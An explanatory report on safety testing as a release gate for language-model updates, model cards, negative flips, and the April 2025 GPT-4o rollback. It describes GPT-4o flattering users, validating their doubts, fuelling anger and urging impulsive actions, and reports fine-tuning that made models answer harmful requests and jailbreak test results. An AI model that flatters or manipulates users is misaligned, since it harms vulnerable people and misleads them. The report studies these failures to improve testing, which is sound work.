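# Safety benchmarks as a release gate for model updates, and keeping model documentation current

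## What a release gate tests and what a model card records

A release gate is a set of tests, together with a decision rule, that a changed AI model must pass before it reaches users. For the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of the tests check behaviour, such as whether the model helps someone build a weapon or how it answers a user who mentions suicide. The changed model is called the candidate, and the model users already have is the baseline. A regression is a behaviour on which the candidate does worse than the baseline. The developer usually publishes a model card or a system card with the release. A model card states the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report that also covers safety tests and safeguards.

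Developers now do all this at short intervals. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers sometimes also change a model without renaming it. OpenAI's GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

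### What can change in a deployed model

Most people use "the model" to mean its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can train a new set from scratch, but many updates keep the base model and redo only the post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, reward signals are used to score the model's own responses, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and merges them into one candidate, which it then has to test as a whole.

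A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its weights stay the same. The clearest case is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when testers used the API (the interface for outside programs) with no system prompt. With a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports a test on software that handles support tickets. When the testers removed key safety constraints, the share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other.

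The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also treats changes to the tools a model can call, its memory or the documents it searches as updates that should pass through a release gate. A company that builds on another firm's model has even less control. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the supplier can alter the product's behaviour by changing the model, even when the product's own code stays the same.

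Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in such safeguards. When a request to the earlier Fable 5 was flagged, Anthropic's own apps sent it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that independent testers therefore had to choose whether to score Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers got.

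Finally, a developer may change how the model is run, by replacing the serving software or by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory. Evidence here on how much precision matters for safety is limited. *Alteron* (2026) tracked small text classifiers through three successive updates and flagged 16 regressions. Only one came from quantization, and the rest came from retraining and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. That was a pilot, and classifiers are much simpler than chat models. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), in which a model with 4 billion parameters helps generate its own training tasks, uses a precaution that takes little effort. Before release, the serving program must identify the candidate it has loaded and reproduce at least 75% of the answers the candidate gave in testing, on up to eight tasks.

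### From candidate to rollout

A developer first needs to establish which versions of the model it is comparing. Training produces many snapshots, fixed versions of the model at one moment, and a test on an early snapshot is weak evidence about the one that is released. Anthropic ran its harmful-request tests on the final snapshot. For the baseline, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to keep the old model runnable and rerun at least a sample of its tests, because a score can change when the grader has changed and the model hasn't. It also advises teams to write down the decision rule before they see any results. Otherwise they can excuse a regression in a release they favour after rejecting another release for the same regression.

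Next the developer runs the suite. Anthropic's covers single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, plus longer conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward something harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult conversations modelled on real use, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get around a model's training to refuse. Both companies ran these tests without the filters that protect the public product, so the results describe the model's own behaviour. A user of the full product would probably see fewer failures.

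Human graders are slow and expensive, so teams often use a judge model, an AI model that marks each answer as safe or unsafe against written criteria. The criteria matter as much as the judge. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flags many such answers, even when they discourage drug use. OpenAI's test with persistent attackers is also strict. If an attacker gets 100 attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all 100. A model that withstood any single attempt 99% of the time would pass about 37% of trials, assuming the attempts were independent.

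The developer then compares the grades with a threshold or with the baseline and decides whether to release the update. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an unusually explicit rule for releasing builds of a marketing assistant. A build goes forward only if it meets all five targets, one of which is a safety pass rate of at least 95%. If any measure falls below 70% of its target (66.5% for safety), the gate rejects the build. Engineers review any build that falls in between.

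At the large developers, people make the most important decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, thinks such decisions are usually good but objects to how they are made. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that Anthropic's new model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it.

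A candidate that passes still doesn't go to everyone at once. For high-risk uses, Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new system answers real requests and staff record the answers without acting on them. In 2025, OpenAI gave candidates to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's, which is a better measure of whether people like a model than of whether it is safe. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT's paying subscribers due to follow within days.

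If the rollout goes badly, the developer returns users to the earlier version. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the public name is a pointer to a stored release, and a rollback moves the pointer to the release from which the current one was trained. A rollback takes longer on a service the size of ChatGPT; OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. If a candidate fails and is repaired, the developer has to rerun the whole suite, because the earlier passes were for the model before the repair.

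### Fixed bars, comparisons and tests that cannot block

A fixed bar is a level that every release must meet, such as "no more than 5% unsafe answers". A comparison tests whether the candidate is worse than the baseline, and by how much. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses a comparison, and doesn't allow accuracy on the test set of any earlier release to drop by more than five percentage points.

A model can fail a gate that sets a minimum score but pass one that limits the drop from the previous release. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt, just short of a 95% minimum like Maiorano's. But that is less than two points below the 96.34% of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, so it would pass a rule that allows a five-point drop. Neither rule was meant for Anthropic's tests, so this is only an illustration. Even the failure against the 95% minimum is doubtful, because Anthropic's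 margin of error of 0.73 points means the true rate could be above 95%.

A fixed threshold and a comparison with the previous version can each miss a decline in safety. A model that fell from 99.9% safe answers to 95.1% would pass a 95% threshold while giving unsafe answers 49 times as often. A comparison would catch that drop but could allow a long series of small ones, each within tolerance of the version before. The result of a comparison also depends on where the test items came from. OpenAI's attackers wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, those models were bound to do badly on it. Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead comes from that choice of prompts. Failing to detect harm is also weaker evidence than showing that the candidate is no worse, a statistical distinction central to *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and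 Incumbent Fallback* (2026).

A blocking evaluation can stop a launch if the model fails it, while a tracked evaluation is only monitored. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. By September 2026, it required GPT-6 Astra to pass blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions, before OpenAI staff could use it.

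Benchmarks also become saturated over time, which means current models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. A release gate built on a saturated benchmark will pass nearly any model. For this reason, OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

### Why a gate counts refusals

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful ones. Developers therefore run a second set of requests, sensitive in subject but legitimate, and count how often the model turns them down. These are Anthropic's results for four models, on single requests:

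| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai | Refusals of benign requests, no system prompt | Same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four, the website's system prompt made the model safer on harmful requests and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless ones. The added refusals look like a small drawback here, though a fraction of a percent is a lot of people on a popular service. A model can also be more helpful but less likely to refuse harmful requests. Among the models compared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the new model helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. A gate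 based on only one of these measures would have ranked it either best or worst in the group.

Filters block some requests that the model itself would answer, and tests run on the model without its filters miss these refusals. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

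### What a clean pass shows

If a candidate's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent test items without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound, the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication.

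A model that passes all 300 items in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 bad answers. To lower this upper limit on the failure rate to one in 100,000, the developer would need the model to pass 300,000 items without a failure.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Anthropic's test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, has sixteen scenarios and generates ten conversations from each. If a model handled all 160 conversations properly, the formula would give a bound of about 1.9%. But conversations from the same scenario resemble one another. If only the scenarios count as independent, n is 16, and the exact calculation gives about 17%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between the two.

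The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to kinds of requests that nobody thought to include. OpenAI built its main safety test set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Ordinary users therefore probably meet fewer failures than the set suggests.

### What the cards contain, and for which version

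A model card can be a short account of what the model is for, how it scored and where it fails. System cards are now much longer, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It outlines the training data and reports tests in seven areas, from the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk and cyberattack skills to the model's welfare. It also includes evidence from outsiders such as Trajectory Labs, a contractor that spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and got no complete working exploit out of that model alone.

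Among readers of a model card, the companies that build products on the model probably have the most at stake. In long test conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without a system prompt and 100% of the time on claude.ai, so Anthropic urges API customers to add their own safety instructions. Independent researchers and commentators like Mowshowitz read each card to see what has changed since the last one.

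That kind of reading is difficult because a card describes one version under one set of test conditions. Policies, graders and test sets change between cards, and OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across them. A new card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones first released. A card's results apply to the snapshot, system prompt and safeguards the developer tested, and changing any of these can make the card out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

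## 2018 to 2024: The first model cards, and evidence that updates undo earlier gains

The first model cards were one or two pages long and were meant mainly for programs such as face detectors and comment filters. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, pointed out that electronic components come with datasheets of test results, while a company adopting a trained model had no standard document to consult. People usually learned about a model's faults after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

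### What the original card asked for

The proposed card has nine headings. Model Details covers who built the model, when and how, and which version it is. Intended Use also lists uses the developer advises against. Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data and Training Data cover how the developer built and tested the model and on what material, and Quantitative Analyses gives the results. The last two headings are Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might keep their training data secret, but asked those that did to give at least basic facts about how the data was spread across different groups.

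"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly calls for results by subgroup. A developer should report how the model does for men and women, for older and younger people, and for combinations such as older men. The argument for combinations comes from a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men as factory workers, and the court reasoned that it could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the detector was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. An overall score would have hidden this. The card should also cover conditions such as camera type and poor lighting, and give margins of error where possible.

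Mitchell and colleagues also included a version entry, which records how the model differs from earlier ones so that readers can check whether they have the latest version and match known bugs to the right one. Their second sample card, for a program that scores how toxic an online comment is, shows results for versions 1 and 5 together. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words like "gay" and "lesbian". After its developers changed how they trained the model, version 5 treated the different terms much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card should be "updated with each new model release".

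"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not specify how large a change counts as a new release, or who should check that the card is accurate. It acknowledges that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and also recommends outside audits.

### Negative flips

The toxicity scorer got better with its updates. But an update that improves a model on average can still break things that used to work, and an Amazon team worked out how to count the damage. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. They used the term negative flip for a test item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the opposite. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all N test items that are negative flips:

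NFR = (number of items the baseline got right and the candidate gets wrong) / N

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell how large either rate is.

Suppose a company tests a customer-service model on 1,000 questions (the numbers are invented). The baseline answers 900 correctly and the candidate answers 920:

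| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Baseline wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the negative flip rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. How much this matters depends on who asked those 50 questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions are in Spanish, the baseline answered 90 of them correctly, and 40 of the 50 negative flips are in Spanish. If the candidate fixes none of the Spanish errors, accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for Spanish speakers and rises from 90% to nearly 97% for everyone else. A gate that checks only overall accuracy would let the candidate through, but a results table broken down by language, as Mitchell and colleagues wanted, would show the drop for Spanish speakers.

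Negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network, trained the same way from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 cut errors sharply but still produced about 3% negative flips. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that many different settings of a network's weights give about the same average error, each with mistakes on different images, and a new training run may end at any of them.

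To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the training images that the old model got right. In a test with a smaller network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of several networks lowered the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but needed about 15 times as many parameters, which is impractical for most products.

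*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to security. It counts cases in which an update loses the old model's resistance to manipulated inputs. A developer who tests only on ordinary inputs would miss these cases. Research on the basic problem has continued, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

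### Negative flips in language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) looked for negative flips in language models. They considered a company that adapts a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model's developer releases a new version, the company has to train a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues did this for four updates in the Llama, Phi and Vicuna families, on tasks that included everyday reasoning, school mathematics and summarising conversations.

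Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a described scene continues, rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2. The negative flip rate, the share of all questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, was 10.27%. The positive flip rate must therefore have been about 10.44%, so roughly one question in five changed between right and wrong even though the score barely moved. Updates with small gains in accuracy tended to bring more negative flips than updates with large ones. On the same test, Phi 1.5 was more than twice as accurate as Phi 1, and the negative flip rate was only 2.47%. Part of the reason is that Phi 1 got just 32% of the questions right, so fewer answers could change from right to wrong.

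Their remedy was a second round of training for the new adapter. When the adapter predicts the next word fragment correctly, this training pulls it toward the new model's output, and otherwise toward the old model's. For the Llama update, this cut negative flips by about 40%, to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so some of the reduction came from fewer errors overall. But errors fell by only about a quarter, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole reduction in flips.

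It worked less well when the old and new models were far apart. On HellaSwag it slightly increased negative flips between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, and on the mathematics test it lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy by three points because Phi 1 was too weak to be worth imitating. Echterhoff and colleagues also warned that the new model might pick up the old one's biases, which they did not test. None of their tasks measured safety, so the rate of negative flips in refusals of harmful requests could be higher or lower.

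They also argued for counting some changes that the negative flip rate ignores. If both versions get a question wrong but give different wrong answers, accuracy stays the same and there is no negative flip, but a user who had learned to work around the old mistake may still be caught out by the new one.

### Two snapshots of GPT-4

The public debate about whether updates make chatbots worse owes a lot to Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. OpenAI offered two dated snapshots each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through its API, from March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues gave all four the same questions. Some of their results were:

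| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (accuracy) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Programs that passed tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same programs with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

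The programming result is the clearest case of a measured drop caused by the format of the answers. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems, asked for only the code, and sent each reply straight to an online judge that runs programs. The June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. With the extra text removed, the June version solved nine more problems than the March version. Its code had probably improved, although 50 problems is a small sample.

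The drop was still a real failure, because the model had been told to return only code and stopped doing so. A company whose software ran GPT-4's replies automatically would have seen most of them fail. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with an update that made the model better at programming but broke customers' products.

The prime-number test had 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, which gives a score of about 50% without any mathematics. In March, GPT-4 had followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four, little more than a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues did not ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction after the update, and much less from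 any loss of mathematical ability.

Output format could also make an update look better than it was. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had sometimes found the right answer, but in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

Chen and colleagues tested safety with 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and read all the replies themselves. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June and resisted a jailbreak much better. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more, though a change from two to eight out of 100 could be partly chance. GPT-4's refusals also became shorter and explained less. It gave its opinion on 22.1% of survey questions in June, down from 97.6%. Whether that drop counts as a regression depends on the developer's policy, since a developer might want a model to hold back on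 political opinions.

Individual answers also flipped. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these changes are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. When Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on the opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs. Separating real regressions from this noise requires a significance test.

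*ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. According to Chen and colleagues, the project found smaller changes than they did, mostly under 5% on common benchmarks. For their own study, Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to show that large changes were possible, and did not claim to measure how much ChatGPT had changed overall.

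### Harmless training data can weaken safety

OpenAI did not publish what it had changed between the two snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could only guess at causes. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported controlled experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a small dataset), as companies routinely do to adapt a model to their own product. Some of the experiments deliberately used harmful data, but those most relevant to ordinary updates used data that anyone would consider harmless.

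Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on a set of questions about images. Each model went through the data once, and for Llama 2 they followed the official recipe. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4, the judge model, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5. The system prompt stayed the same within each comparison, so it could not explain a difference.

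Safety got worse in every case. Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. Training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2 started out much safer, but its rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% with the image questions.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the damage. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be as helpful as possible may work against its tendency to refuse. Their experiments did not show which is right. Larger training steps and smaller batches of data generally made the damage worse, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst-affected categories, so a release gate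 that tested only a few other categories could have missed much of the damage.

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original rate. Qi and colleagues recommended that developers retest a model after fine-tuning and not release it if it fails. Both models are now long out of date, and the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones. But the experiment is good evidence that a developer cannot assume a safe model is still safe after a well-meant change.

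### The first rules on when to test again

A full round of testing is slow and expensive, so a developer needs a rule for which changes require one. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, was among the earliest attempts to set such rules. Anthropic promised model cards for "significant new models" but did not say how large a change counted as significant. It also promised that, if it offered customers automated fine-tuning, it would automatically test the resulting models to make sure they had not become more harmful. A month later, Qi and colleagues published results showing that fine-tuning could make models more harmful.

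The policy's main concern was catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, required extra safeguards once a model could do certain things, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons. To decide whether a new or changed model needed a full assessment, Anthropic would first compare it with the last model that had been through one. Either of two triggers was enough:

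- The model's performance on relevant automated tests had improved as much as it would from at least four times the "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up since the last full assessment.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. A better algorithm that gives the same gain as four times the training computation counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning adds. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. If neither trigger applied and the officer did not order an assessment, the policy said "no further testing is necessary".

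This design catches gradual growth that comparing each update only with the one before would miss. If every release raises effective compute by half, no single release comes close to a factor of four, but the third release after a full assessment is at about 3.4 times the starting point and the fourth at about 5.1 times. Because Anthropic measured from the last full assessment, the fourth release would trigger a new one.

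The triggers could not catch the kind of damage that Qi and colleagues found, and Anthropic did not design them to. One pass through a small dataset adds very little effective compute and can take far less than six months. The full assessment also had a different purpose. It was meant to measure what a determined attacker could do with the model, so Anthropic planned to test versions without safety training, because that training might hide dangerous abilities. Such a test could give the same results before and after a model began to answer harmful requests it used to refuse, and only ordinary safety testing would show the change.

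The timing was also fairly loose. Anthropic said it would make the preliminary comparisons "routinely" but set no interval, and a full assessment should "ideally" be finished within about a month of a trigger. The original policy had called for tests every three months to keep track of fine-tuning. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. Anthropic also disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, which it judged had posed minimal risk.

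Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had both triggers, but version 3.0, from February 2026, reorganised the policy around documents called Risk Reports.

### What 32,000 model cards left out

Anthropic had promised to publish cards for its own models, but most developers had made no such promise. The best evidence of what they wrote comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 1, 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

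What the card contained was another matter. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even among the 100 most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. These sections tended to give a single score for the whole test set rather than the breakdown by subgroup that Mitchell and colleagues had made their main demand. Over time, the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

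The environmental section was the rarest, and about 85% of the existing ones came from software that trains a model and writes part of its card automatically. Automating more of the card may help, since developers seem more likely to document something when it takes no effort. However, a program can fill in an energy figure much more easily than it can describe a model's weaknesses.

One of Liang's co-authors, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. The team then compared the change in these models' downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models. The evidence that good cards attract users was mixed. Downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, with a margin of error from about 11% to 47%. The first batch of 26 showed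 no clear effect, possibly because Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the cards were added.

Liang and colleagues described ease of updating as an advantage of model cards, but they counted sections and did not measure whether developers revised a card when the model changed. A keyword search also cannot show whether a section is accurate.

Cards seem to have become fuller since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards covered evaluation metrics. The sample was small and deliberately included a wide range of models, so this figure is not directly comparable with Liang and colleagues' 15.4%. About 40% of the cards still did not name any unsuitable uses for the model, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

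## 2025: Model changes that passed the tests or were never tested

By 2025 the large developers tested most new models before release, and researchers had shown why small updates need testing too. Several changes still went wrong that year after passing their tests, and others reached users untested. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their own failures, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published shorter ones. A company has reasons to understate its own mistakes, but these accounts contain details of internal testing that outsiders rarely see.

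### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People on social media mostly mocked the flattery, but the more serious problem, as OpenAI described it a week later, was that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

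The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI also found that memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

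Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while signals based on popularity give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Two changes each move 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to the popularity signals. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6, so a team that tested them separately would see no reversal. With both, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

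OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, with four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
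| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test in the release process measured sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had no required pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

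The A/B test was even less suited to finding the problem, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up data and then used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of its quality. A high score could therefore mean that the model was more useful or only that it was better at pleasing people.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers disliked the update. They had not been asked to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule these testers.

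Willison is probably right, though the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The warning was vague, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that held back every update that made testers uneasy might release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to ask the testers what bothered them and write a quick test for it. To test for sycophancy, staff could have given both models a few dozen bad plans and counted how often each praised them.

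By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the update was causing problems. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, while paying subscribers waited a little longer.

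OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was indirect or came only from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, and test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
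- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- It would sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour mattered most, because it addressed the decision that had let this update through. OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's concern would have to be to block a launch. An alpha phase also shares a weakness with the A/B test, since volunteers may enjoy flattery too. It would help mainly if OpenAI asked volunteers for detailed comments rather than only counting their ratings.

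The last promise concerned documentation. OpenAI published system cards for big launches, and it had expected this update to be subtle. It therefore did not announce the update proactively, and its release notes described the changes in too little detail. Users who noticed that ChatGPT was suddenly full of praise had no good way to check whether the model had changed.

### Grok's instructions

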